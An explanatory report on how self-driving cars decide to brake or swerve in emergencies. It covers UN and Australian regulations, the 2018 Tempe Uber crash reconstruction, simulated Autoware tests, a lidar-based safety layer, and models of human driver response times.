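# Predictability and human understanding of AI-made emergency manoeuvres in self-driving cars

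## Emergency manoeuvres and the systems that make them

A car travelling along a city street at 50 km/h brakes hard. The driver behind brakes too, looks past the car and sees an empty road. Nobody in the first car touched the pedal. Software made the decision, and engineers trained part of that software on examples of driving instead of writing it all line by line.

Many new cars can brake on their own, and a smaller number carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The car in the scene may have stopped for a pedestrian the driver behind couldn't see because of a parked van, or it may have stopped because of a false sensor reading. The driver behind can't tell which as it happens, and may not be able to tell afterwards unless someone can find out what the software was responding to.

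### What counts as an emergency manoeuvre

An emergency manoeuvre is hard braking or abrupt steering to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines the term more exactly for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. Under the regulation, a car is at "imminent collision risk" when it is heading for a collision that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared (m/s²) cannot avoid. An emergency manoeuvre is what the system then does to avoid or soften the impact.

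The same regulation contains a cruder test, under which any braking demand above 5.0 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ when a car brakes suddenly with no hazard to justify it, known as phantom braking, and the demand exceeds the threshold even though no collision was imminent. The cruder test is easier to apply from outside because anyone with the right data can measure a deceleration. Whether a collision was imminent is a matter of judgement, since a successful manoeuvre prevents the collision.

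The rules for automatic emergency braking (AEB) also use the figure of 5 m/s². AEB applies the brakes when it computes that a collision is imminent, whoever is driving. UN Regulation No. 152, which governs AEB in cars and vans, requires the system to command a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s² once it has detected a possible imminent collision. A consultation draft of the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reproduces the regulation's current text.

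A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw loose shopping off a seat. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 5), or about 19.3 metres, to stop. This is a little over four car lengths and takes 2.8 seconds. The table compares this with other decelerations that appear in the two sets of rules, with distances and times calculated the same way.

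| Deceleration | Where the figure appears | Distance to stop from 50 km/h | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | Normal limit on braking during an automated lane change (United Nations) | 48.2 m | 6.9 s |
| 4 m/s² | Target ceiling when the system stops the car because the driver has not taken over (United Nations) | 24.1 m | 3.5 s |
| 5 m/s² | Emergency threshold (United Nations) and AEB minimum (Australian Government) | 19.3 m | 2.8 s |
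| 9 m/s² | Benchmark for a dry road with good grip (Australian Government) | 10.7 m | 1.5 s |

These distances exclude travel before the brakes reach the stated deceleration. A human driver who takes one second to react covers another 13.9 metres before braking. The 5 m/s² figures are the decelerations the software commands, and on ice the tyres may deliver much less.

Swerving is subject to tighter conditions than braking. Under the United Nations lane-keeping rules, a system may steer across a lane marking in an emergency only if its sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough to judge the danger. The swerve must be at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for others. It must not hit anyone in its path or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. The system should also try not to swerve for a hazard that was within sensor range before it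 became urgent. Presumably the car should have slowed earlier for such a hazard, which leaves swerving across a line mainly for things that appear suddenly. Drivers alongside will therefore tend to encounter this manoeuvre in the situations that gave the least warning.

### AEB, driver assistance and automated driving

Three kinds of system could have braked the car in the opening scene. They differ most clearly in who should have been watching the road.

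With AEB alone, the human drives and watches the road throughout. The system does nothing until it computes that a collision is imminent. The Australian Government draft requires it to work at least between 10 and 60 km/h. When the car is closing on another car too fast for braking alone to prevent a collision, the system must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes, or by the time braking starts if the danger emerges too late for that. The driver can override it at any time, for instance by steering or flooring the accelerator.

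AEB is not required to prevent every crash. On a dry road, the original version of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) required a passenger car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h to stop without touching it. A car approaching at 60 km/h could hit the stationary car at up to 35 km/h and still pass. If a pedestrian was crossing the road, a car approaching at 60 km/h could hit them at up to 45 km/h.

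The wording has since changed in a way that affects what people can understand of these manoeuvres. Under the 2020 text, manufacturers were to design AEB so that it would not brake where "the driver would not recognise an impending collision". Under the current text, as the Australian Government reproduces it, they are to avoid braking where there is "no risk of an imminent collision". The test is now the danger itself rather than what the driver could perceive. On a plain reading, a car may now brake for a real hazard that its driver would never have noticed, and this counts as correct operation under the rules. This is probably the right change for safety, but it also means that a driver who saw no reason for the braking has weaker evidence of a fault than before.

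Driver assistance does more than AEB. It steers, brakes and accelerates for long stretches of ordinary driving. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states that the driver is still responsible and must permanently monitor the surroundings and the system. It places these systems at Level 2 on the widely used scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation everywhere).

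The regulation acknowledges that the better the assistance works, the more drivers trust it and the less closely they supervise it. It therefore requires the system to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both. If the driver does not respond, the system gives warnings and finally stops the car. But the regulation also acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else. If the car then brakes hard, this driver may be as surprised as the one behind, despite being legally required to supervise the car.

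An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, applies the term to SAE Levels 3 to 5. While an ADS is active, it is responsible for monitoring the road.

Under the United Nations lane-keeping rules, a driver must stay belted in the seat and be ready to take over when the system issues a request. If the driver ignores the request, the system starts to bring the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over. The lane-keeping rules also give the system more authority in an emergency than AEB has. If the driver tries to switch the system off during an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay the handover until the risk of collision has gone, and it may weaken or suppress any driver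 input that would cause a collision.

International law does not yet cover the full range of ADS. Regulation 157 was a first step and covers only lane keeping on motorway-type roads. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Those rules are not yet in force under the main treaty on vehicle approval. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's member countries on 30 July, and it becomes a binding regulation unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. It will therefore probably take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027.

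One car can carry all three kinds of system. The United Nations lane-keeping rules require AEB to stay on when the driver switches lane keeping off. A driver behind, who sees brake lights and a car that is suddenly much closer, therefore cannot tell which system acted, and the person in the front seat may not know either. Whether a human should have been paying attention at the time depends on which system it was.

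### How engineers build the software

These legal definitions do not depend on how the software works. A manufacturer can meet them with hand-written rules, a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions or billions of numbers during training) or a mixture of the two. There are two main designs for automated driving.

The older design is a chain of modules. Detection uses data from cameras, and often from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), to produce a list of objects such as cars and cyclists. Tracking follows those objects from one moment to the next to work out their speed and direction. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and planning then chooses the car's path and speed. Each module passes its result to the next in a form that engineers have defined, so they can inspect those results afterwards.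 If the car braked for a cyclist who was not there, they may find the cyclist in the detection output. The weakness of this design is that mistakes pass down the chain, so a planner that is working correctly may still brake for a cyclist who was detected in error.

The other design, which engineers call end-to-end, replaces the chain with one network that turns camera images into a path. Engineers train it on large amounts of recorded or simulated driving, and it need not produce a list of objects at any point. This removes the hand-made boundaries where a module might discard useful information, such as the way a pedestrian is leaning. However, those boundaries were also the natural places to look for faults, and nobody has assigned a meaning to the many intermediate quantities the network computes.

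A learned planner is a neural network, trained on driving data or in simulation, that outputs the car's intended path and speed. It can be the last module in a chain or an entire end-to-end network. The planner in a modular design may therefore be just as hard to interpret as an end-to-end one, though its inputs are easier to read.

Either design may also have a safety layer, a separate check, usually rule-based, that can override the planner and brake. A simple one divides the distance to an obstacle by the speed at which the car is closing on it, and brakes when the result falls below a set number of seconds. AEB can do this job in a car that also has driver assistance. A safety layer makes part of the car's behaviour easier to understand, because engineers can write the rule down and test it. However, a hard stop may then come either from the planner or from the safety layer overriding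 a planner that would have kept going. The two look the same from outside the car, but if the braking was a mistake, they point to quite different faults.

The large operators' systems no longer divide neatly into modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, described its software in December 2025 as one large model that its engineers can train from end to end. Within that model, one component still combines the sensor data to identify objects, another predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path, and a further check validates that path. Tesla is closer to the pure end-to-end design. It announced in the release notes for version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, in early 2024, that a single network trained on video had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Despite its name,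 the product is driver assistance in customers' cars, so a human must supervise it.

These brief descriptions come from the companies themselves, and an outsider cannot learn from them how often a safety layer overrides the planner, or by what rule. Both companies update their software frequently, so a car on the road in late 2026 may not match either description.

### Predicting, explaining, recording and answering

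People who say they cannot understand what a self-driving car did may be making any of four distinct complaints.

Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do next from what they can see. It matters before an emergency manoeuvre, when a driver behind still has time to leave a larger gap. The United Nations lane-keeping rules require an ordinary lane change to be "predictable and manageable" for other road users, but their clauses on emergency manoeuvres contain no matching requirement. The system must signal emergency braking, and must normally signal a swerve that takes it well into another lane, but it gives these signals only as the manoeuvre begins. It is hard to see how the drafters could have required more, since an emergency is by definition a situation the system did not resolve gently.

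An explanation gives the reason the car braked, after the event. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the system's action. "It braked because a pedestrian was near the kerb" may be plausible, and there may even have been a pedestrian, but the explanation is unfaithful if the real cause was a reflection on a wet road. A car can be predictable without a faithful explanation, since regular passengers may learn that it always brakes at a certain junction without anyone knowing why.

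A record is stored data about what happened, such as the car's speed, its braking and which system was active. A complete record of these may still not show the cause. An accurate log of a 6 m/s² braking demand shows that the car braked hard, but not whether it should have.

The person or company responsible for a manoeuvre is the one that must pay, stand trial or repair the software. A court can sometimes decide who is responsible without knowing why the software braked, if the law makes a manufacturer liable for certain harms regardless of fault. Engineers may also establish exactly why a car stopped needlessly and still disagree with the driver who hit it from behind about who was at fault.

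## How the system decides to brake or swerve

Suppose the car from the opening scene is doing 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van, 20 metres ahead. In a modular system, the software detects an object, tracks it, predicts its path, works out how urgent the situation is, chooses an action and sends a command to the brakes. It repeats this chain many times a second. A mistake at any step can cause an unnecessary hard stop or prevent a necessary one.

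### From a sensor reading to a predicted path

A lidar scan is a cloud of points, each marking a spot where laser light bounced off something. To detect objects, the software groups points that lie close together and treats each group as an object. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental braking system that works this way. The system can get a pedestrian's position from one scan, but it has to compare positions over time to get their speed.

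Tracking software estimates an object's speed by matching the objects in one scan to those in the next. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the lidar scanned ten times a second. When a pedestrian came into view, the software had no usable speed for them during the first two scans and no stable track during the first three. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.2 metres in the roughly 0.3 seconds that three scans take. Designers therefore have to choose whether the car brakes early, based on position alone, or waits for a speed. Braking early risks stopping for something that is about to move out of the way.

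Prediction turns the track into one or more possible paths. The software may extend the object's current motion, or it may classify the object first and assume that it will behave like others of its kind. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction failure in Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, during tests in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test town. While turning left on a green light, the car slowed to a stop and blocked the junction. It was giving way to a car on the crossing road, which was facing a red light. Autoware's prediction module didn't take traffic lights into account, so it predicted that the other car would carry on through. The software had the other car's position and speed right, and stopping would have been sensible if the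 prediction had been correct.

### How urgent is it?

The simplest measure of urgency is time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13.9 metres per second is 1.4 seconds away. If the car or the object is speeding up or slowing down, the software instead solves for the first time *t* at which the gap reaches zero:

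gap − (closing speed × *t*) − ½ × (relative acceleration × *t*²) = 0

Relative acceleration here is the car's own acceleration minus the object's.

Engineers use the brake threat number to judge whether the car can still stop, which time to collision doesn't show. It is the deceleration needed divided by the deceleration available. Stopping from speed *v* within a distance *d* takes a deceleration of *v*²/(2*d*), so our car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 20), or 4.8 m/s². If the tyres and road allow 8 m/s², the brake threat number is 0.6. At 1, only immediate full braking will prevent a collision, and above 1 braking alone can't prevent it. A car doing 100 km/h with the same 1.4 seconds to collision would need 9.6 m/s², giving a brake threat number of 1.2, so it couldn't stop in time.

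The available deceleration is an estimate. If the software assumes 8 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the software calculates a brake threat number of 0.6 for the car at 50 km/h, when the true number is 1.2.

A related measure, time to brake, is how long the car can wait before braking fully and still stop in time. At 8 m/s² our car needs 12.1 metres to stop, which leaves 7.9 metres to spare, a distance it covers in 0.57 seconds. That margin has to cover every delay. Waiting for a stable track takes 0.3 seconds. The simulated brakes in the study by Pan and colleagues do nothing for 0.2 seconds after the command arrives, then build up towards full force over roughly another 0.15 seconds. Together these delays exceed 0.57 seconds, so a car that waited for a stable track before braking would probably still be moving when it reached the pedestrian.

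### Braking or steering

The car might also avoid the pedestrian by steering around them. A simple calculation compares the road distance each option needs. Braking at a deceleration *a* needs the stopping distance given earlier, *v*²/(2*a*).

To steer clear, the car must move sideways by some width *w*. With a constant sideways acceleration *a*_lat, this takes a time of √(2*w*/*a*_lat), during which the car continues forward at speed *v*:

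sidestepping distance = *v* × √(2*w*/*a*_lat)

The distance needed to stop grows with the square of the speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to it, so above some speed swerving needs less road. The two distances are equal when *v* = 2*a* × √(2*w*/*a*_lat), where *a* is the braking deceleration, *w* is the sideways distance the car must move and *a*_lat is its sideways acceleration. For *a* = 8 m/s², *w* = 2 m and *a*_lat = 5 m/s², this speed is 14.3 m/s, or about 51 km/h.

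| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to sidestep |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 7.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 12.4 m |
| 80 km/h | 30.9 m | 19.9 m |
| 130 km/h | 81.5 m | 32.3 m |

The calculation overstates the benefit of steering, because at the end of the sidestep the car is still moving sideways at 4.5 metres per second and will continue across the next lane unless it corrects this. If it has to finish the 2 metres pointing straight ahead, it must spend half the manoeuvre accelerating sideways and the other half cancelling that motion. This raises the crossover speed to about 73 km/h.

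The formulas also leave out the delays before either manoeuvre starts, the limited grip that braking and steering share, and any traffic in the next lane. A stationary obstacle is easier to avoid than a pedestrian, who may walk into the space the car is steering towards. A car that brakes too late still hits the obstacle more slowly, but one that swerves too late may hit it at nearly full speed or hit something else. This is presumably part of why the United Nations rules put tighter conditions on swerving.

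Sometimes braking cannot prevent a collision. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware against an oncoming car that drifted out of its lane towards the Autoware vehicle, a situation they treat as requiring a sideways move. Autoware never steered away in 153 runs, and its position in the lane shifted by at most 3.4 centimetres. The vehicles collided in 109 of the runs, and Autoware slowed by more than 1 metre per second in fewer than half of those.

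A system that chooses to brake must also decide how hard and when. When another car cut in front, Autoware braked at an average of about 2 m/s², almost regardless of the deceleration required, which ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s². None of these runs ended in a collision, but a driver behind would have seen much the same braking for a trivial cut-in as for a dangerous one. In the tests where Autoware turned right across another car's path, 36 runs ended in a collision even though its average braking was close to what the situation required. It had braked gently at first and lost most of its speed in the last second.

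### The Tempe crash, stage by stage

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to supervise it. The technology is now old, but the public record of the crash remains one of the clearest accounts of how a chain of modules can fail.

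The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport crashes, reconstructed what the software had computed in the seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
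| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown | Switched between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. If the system had predicted her path correctly 5.6 seconds before impact, steady braking of about 1.8 m/s², well within the range of ordinary driving, would have been enough.

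Herzberg was walking across the road, but Uber's software failed to predict her path because of how it made predictions. It combined an object's past positions with a goal that depended on the object's class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no past and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up again, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

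The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict the person's path only from their observed motion, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

According to the NTSB's final report, the system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent and that avoiding it would require exceeding its braking limits. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited changes in deceleration to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching full braking would take 1.4 seconds.

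Uber had also programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, into the response to any emergency. During this pause the software held back its planned braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could set off unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that action suppression took effect in this crash. The pause began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended 0.2 seconds before it.

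Even after the pause, the design allowed hard braking only if it would avoid the collision. Otherwise the system was to sound a warning and slow the car gradually. This choice probably mattered a great deal. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the system recognised the emergency, with a 0.2-second delay in the brakes and no limit on how fast the braking built up, it would have hit her at roughly 30 to 40 km/h. This is an estimate, because the car was already slowing gently for a planned right turn and the result depends on its exact speed at that moment.

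The Volvo's own AEB might have acted independently, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to IEEE Spectrum, it did so because Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. The NTSB found that disabling AEB and the collision warning without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

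Because engineers had built the system as a chain, investigators could find what went wrong at each stage. Detection worked, but classification was unstable. A written rule about tracking history turned that instability into bad predictions, and another written rule held back the brakes. Uber could then change those rules. It altered its software to use tracking history to predict paths and allowed automatic braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It also made Volvo's AEB available while its own system was driving. However, the sequence shows the classification at each moment but not why the classifier kept changing it. Investigators also depended on Uber to supply the data and a playback of it.

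Self-driving software can still respond poorly to pedestrians away from crosswalks. When Liu and colleagues had a simulated pedestrian step into the road at a crosswalk, Autoware began braking within 1.5 seconds and hit nobody in 150 runs. When the pedestrian crossed elsewhere, Autoware hit them in 78 of 99 runs, and when it braked at all, it took up to 3.1 seconds to start. Liu and colleagues don't trace the difference to a particular rule or component, so the resemblance to Uber's software may be a coincidence.

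### What a learned planner changes

A specific rule explains why Uber's software discarded its record of Herzberg's movements, and an investigator can find it. A learned planner contains no such rule. Its response to a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road depends on numbers that training adjusted across a vast number of other scenes, perhaps none of them much like this one. Engineers can observe whether the planner brakes, but they can't look up an instruction that explains why. Whether they can find the cause by other means is a separate problem.

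Learned planners can also be sensitive to small differences in their input. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same input, but a car on the road never receives exactly the same input twice. The light changes, the sensor readings contain noise, and the pedestrian is a few centimetres further to the left. These differences usually don't matter, but near the boundary between braking and continuing, they can change the output from one to the other.

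Hand-written rules have such boundaries too. A system that brakes when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds will brake at 1.19 seconds but not at 1.21. But engineers know where a written rule's boundary is and can test on both sides of it. With a learned planner, they have to find the boundary by trying many cases, and it may depend on a combination of factors nobody thought to vary.

Software updates can also make a car's behaviour harder to predict. Uber could change its rule about tracking history without changing the rest of its code. Retraining a network, however, may alter millions of numbers at once, so improving the car's behaviour in one situation can unintentionally change it in another. Rerunning old tests on each new version catches such changes only in the situations the tests cover.

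A test result therefore applies only to the software version tested. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla on a physical track, using version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. It passed all ten test cases, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. Ten cases are few, and a driver can't tell from them how a car running a later version will respond.

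### The same test with different outcomes

In their Autoware assessment, Liu and colleagues ran each of 783 test cases three times in simulation, and some cases ended in a collision in one run but not in another. The details of the runs don't support deep learning as the explanation, at least for these collisions, although Liu and colleagues write that modern automated vehicles behave non-deterministically because they rely on it.

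The clearest example comes from the tests in which another car turned right into Autoware's path. Only three of the 72 cases produced any collisions, and two of them had mixed results:

| Test case | Time to collision at the start, runs without a collision | Time to collision at the start, runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1.26 to 1.28 s (2 runs) | 1.25 s (1 run) |
| 45 | 1.21 s (1 run) | 1.14 to 1.15 s (2 runs) |
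| 71 | None | 1.18 to 1.20 s (3 runs) |

The car braked in every run without a collision but didn't brake at all in the six runs that ended in one. It still had room to avoid those collisions, since braking at 5.6 to 6.1 m/s² would have prevented them and the assessors put the limit on a dry road at about 7.1 m/s².

Perception, the learned software that recognises objects in sensor data, can't have been responsible here, because Liu and colleagues bypassed it and fed the exact positions of the other vehicles into the rest of the system.

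Timing is a more likely explanation for the mixed results. The assessors could not control Autoware's own speed, so repeated runs of the same case did not start in exactly the same way. In both mixed cases, the runs that ended in a collision started with less time to spare than those that did not. For case 44 the difference was as little as a hundredth of a second, in which a car at the test speed of 5 metres per second travels 5 centimetres. One would expect this pattern from a system near some internal threshold, whether an engineer wrote that threshold or training produced it.

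No single cut-off in time to collision separates the safe outcomes from the collisions, though. Case 45 started at 1.21 seconds and ended safely, but case 44 started at 1.25 seconds and ended in a collision. The cases also differed in other ways, such as the speed of the turning car. Liu and colleagues do not identify the component that failed to brake or establish whether it was learned. They ran each case three times partly because the test equipment might vary, and any such variation could also have affected the outcomes.

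Most of the results were repeatable. In the tests where another car turned left across Autoware's path, each of the 99 cases gave the same result in all three runs, with 55 always ending in a collision and 44 never ending in one. Mixed results were somewhat more common when Autoware turned left across traffic. In those tests, all five cases that had any collisions also had runs without one.

The runs suggest that a difference of a few centimetres can decide whether the car brakes. If so, passing a test once is weak evidence that the car will pass again, for hand-written software as much as for learned software. The results should not be carried over to commercial robotaxis, because Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 kinds of test, and Liu and colleagues estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic at about 1,000 times that of an average human driver.

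### A safety layer around the planner

A safety layer can limit a learned planner without anyone having to understand the planner. For example, it might brake whenever the planned path would raise the brake threat number to 1 or above.

Pan and colleagues, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, designed a safety layer of this kind as a last resort. It has its own lidar, mounted low at the front of the car to detect nearby objects that the main system's roof lidar may miss. It runs on its own small computer and can apply the brakes directly. It receives only the planned path from the main system, so a fault in the main system's cameras or object recognition does not spread to it.

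The safety layer first works out which part of the road the car is about to cover. On a straight road this is a strip as wide as the car. In a bend the car's corners sweep out a wider area, so the software follows all four corners along the planned path and draws a corridor around them. It then ignores every lidar point outside the corridor, so that parked cars and kerbs beside the path don't trigger the brakes.

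The shape of this corridor strongly affects whether the system detects an obstacle in time. Pan and colleagues placed a simulated post at the corridor's outer edge and drove towards it at up to 30 km/h, on a straight road and around bends of different tightness. With their corridor, the system detected the post in every trial and the car always stopped in time. With a simpler parallelogram-shaped area, the system also detected the post every time, but too late to prevent a collision in 36% of trials. With a strip traced from the two rear corners, it missed the post in 58% of trials.

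Once an object is inside the corridor, the layer can brake on two kinds of evidence. The first is position. If the object stays within the car's stopping distance for two scans, the car brakes without waiting for a speed estimate. If the object is very close and blocks enough of the corridor, the car brakes at once. This rule applies only until the software has a stable track of the object.

The other kind of evidence is timing. Using the object's speed, the software calculates whether the object will still be in the corridor when the car gets there, along with the time to brake and the brake threat number. If the situation is critical for three scans in a row, the car brakes. The software can also combine weaker evidence of both kinds. It gives each a score between 0 and 1 and computes:

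combined risk = 1 − (1 − position score) × (1 − timing score)

Two scores of 0.7, each below the braking threshold of 0.89, give a combined risk of 0.91. The car brakes only after the combined risk has stayed above the threshold for two scans.

Pan and colleagues tested these braking rules on 200,000 simulated encounters with a braking car ahead and another 200,000 with a pedestrian-sized target crossing the road. The car's speed ranged from 3 to 30 km/h. With a car ahead, the layer failed to brake in only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. It missed these when the car crept up to a stationary vehicle so slowly that neither timing measure became critical before they touched.

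The layer did much worse with crossing targets, failing to brake in 24% of the 34,663 avoidable collisions. Once the software has a stable track, it stops using the position rule, and a narrow target crossing the corridor may not meet the timing rule until the gap is small. In the other 76%, the layer issued a command to brake, but the car did not necessarily stop in time. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before the impact would have occurred and only 0.05 seconds before full braking could no longer have prevented it. The simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, so in many of these cases the car probably still hit the target, at a somewhat lower speed.

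The results on false alarms are harder to interpret. With a car ahead, the layer braked unnecessarily in 4 of 18 harmless encounters, or 22%. There were only 18 because nearly all the simulated encounters would have ended in a collision without braking. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 48%. The crossing tests included 71,497 harmless encounters, and the layer braked in 799 of them, or 1.1%. Real traffic contains far more harmless encounters than dangerous ones. If one crossing in 1,000 were an avoidable collision, a rate of 1.1% would produce about 11 needless stops for each avoidable collision. Since the layer brakes in only 76% of avoidable collisions, that is about 15 needless stops for every justified one. Pan and colleagues accept the missed crossings partly to keep needless stops rare, arguing that the main system should deal with most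 crossing pedestrians first.

No planner took part in these braking tests. The simulation gave the rules one object at a time, with artificial noise added to its position and speed. The study therefore shows how the rules respond to particular objects, but not how often they would prevent a crash caused by a planner's mistake. The layer also depends on the planner, because the corridor follows the planned path and the layer ignores everything outside it. If the planner suddenly changes its path towards a cyclist in the next lane, the layer can't respond to the cyclist until the new path puts them inside the corridor, and by then it may be too late to stop.

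A layer that can only brake also relies on braking being safe. In two of the roundabout cases tested by Liu and colleagues, Autoware went ahead of a merging car and then braked almost to a standstill just past the point where their paths met. The merging car hit it from behind in all six runs. Pan and colleagues report that their safety layer never caused a collision by braking, but their simulation had no vehicle following the car.

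## How the manoeuvre differs from a human driver's

A human driver approaching the parked van would also have to see the pedestrian, judge the danger and act. But people rely largely on what they expect to happen, rather than rebuilding their picture of the road from scratch many times a second. In an emergency, much of the delay comes from finding out that the expectation was wrong.

### How people respond

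Drivers normally assume that others will stay in their lanes and give way when they should. Nobody could pass an oncoming car on a narrow road at normal speed without that assumption. An emergency begins when something contradicts the assumption. The driver has to notice this, accept that the situation has changed, choose what to do, and then move a foot or turn the wheel.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a simulated driver that goes through these steps. In one run it followed another car at 54 km/h with a time headway (the gap divided by the follower's speed) of 1.5 seconds, and the car ahead braked hard. For 0.6 seconds the simulated driver didn't perceive the braking. People perceive a car ahead slowing by seeing its image grow, and they can't detect the growth until it is fast enough. Another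 0.6 seconds passed while evidence built up that the current plan was bad. Moving the foot between the pedals took 0.2 seconds. The car had covered 21 metres by the time it began to slow.

The simulated driver keeps its plan until accumulated surprise reaches a threshold. It then compares a limited number of new plans and scores each for collision risk, safety margin, lane departure, harsh control movements and lost speed. Its braking delays closely match the human response times in a meta-analysis.

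Human drivers brake harder when the situation is more urgent, and they tend to swerve if they have clear space to do so. Many also press the brake pedal too gently at first, which is why car makers fit brake assist, which adds braking force when the driver presses the pedal suddenly.

Uncertainty about other people can delay a response much more than slow reflexes do. Schumann and colleagues describe a driving simulator study at the University of Leeds in which an oncoming car steered into the participant's lane at one of three angles, with the same time to collision in each version. When the car cut across steeply, most participants escaped towards the opposite lane, and when it came only partly into their lane, they typically passed it on the shoulder side. At the middle angle, it headed straight for them and most of them crashed. Typical response times, measured from the start of the incursion,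 were about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. Participants probably crashed because they couldn't tell where the other car was going, so no escape route looked safe.

### The surprise-based model

Traffic researchers used to assume standard reaction times for drivers. One influential set of figures from 2000 allowed about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that fixed figures fail because response time depends on how the situation unfolds. They work at Waymo, which wanted a human benchmark for its own cars.

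A fixed reaction time also leaves open when to start measuring. If a car ahead brakes for a red light, the driver behind expects it and may have slowed already, so measuring that driver's reaction from the brake lights would make no sense. The surprise-based model measures from the first visible evidence that contradicts what the driver expected, such as the brake lights of a car on a motorway with no traffic ahead of it.

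The evidence then builds up. For a car closing on another from behind, Engström and colleagues treat the evidence as complete when the image of the car ahead is widening at 0.05 radians per second, about 3 degrees. They call the interval between the first surprising evidence and this point the ramp-up time. The average response time, in seconds, is:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The average driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the danger becomes obvious at once, and in 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become obvious. Both figures include the foot movement and any lag before the car starts to slow.

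These numbers come from only 36 events, which Engström and colleagues took from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. They reviewed 60 rear-end crashes and near-crashes and excluded those in which the driver looked away, was drowsy or never responded, and a few with data problems. None of the 36 involved a pedestrian. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in response time.

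The formula did better at predicting averages from four earlier simulator experiments, in which the car ahead braked unexpectedly:

| Time headway | Deceleration of the car ahead | Average response observed | Response predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
| 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

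The average reaction times range from one second to three, so no single value could fit them all. But the formula underestimates people's reaction time in three of the four experiments, by 0.8 seconds in the slowest.

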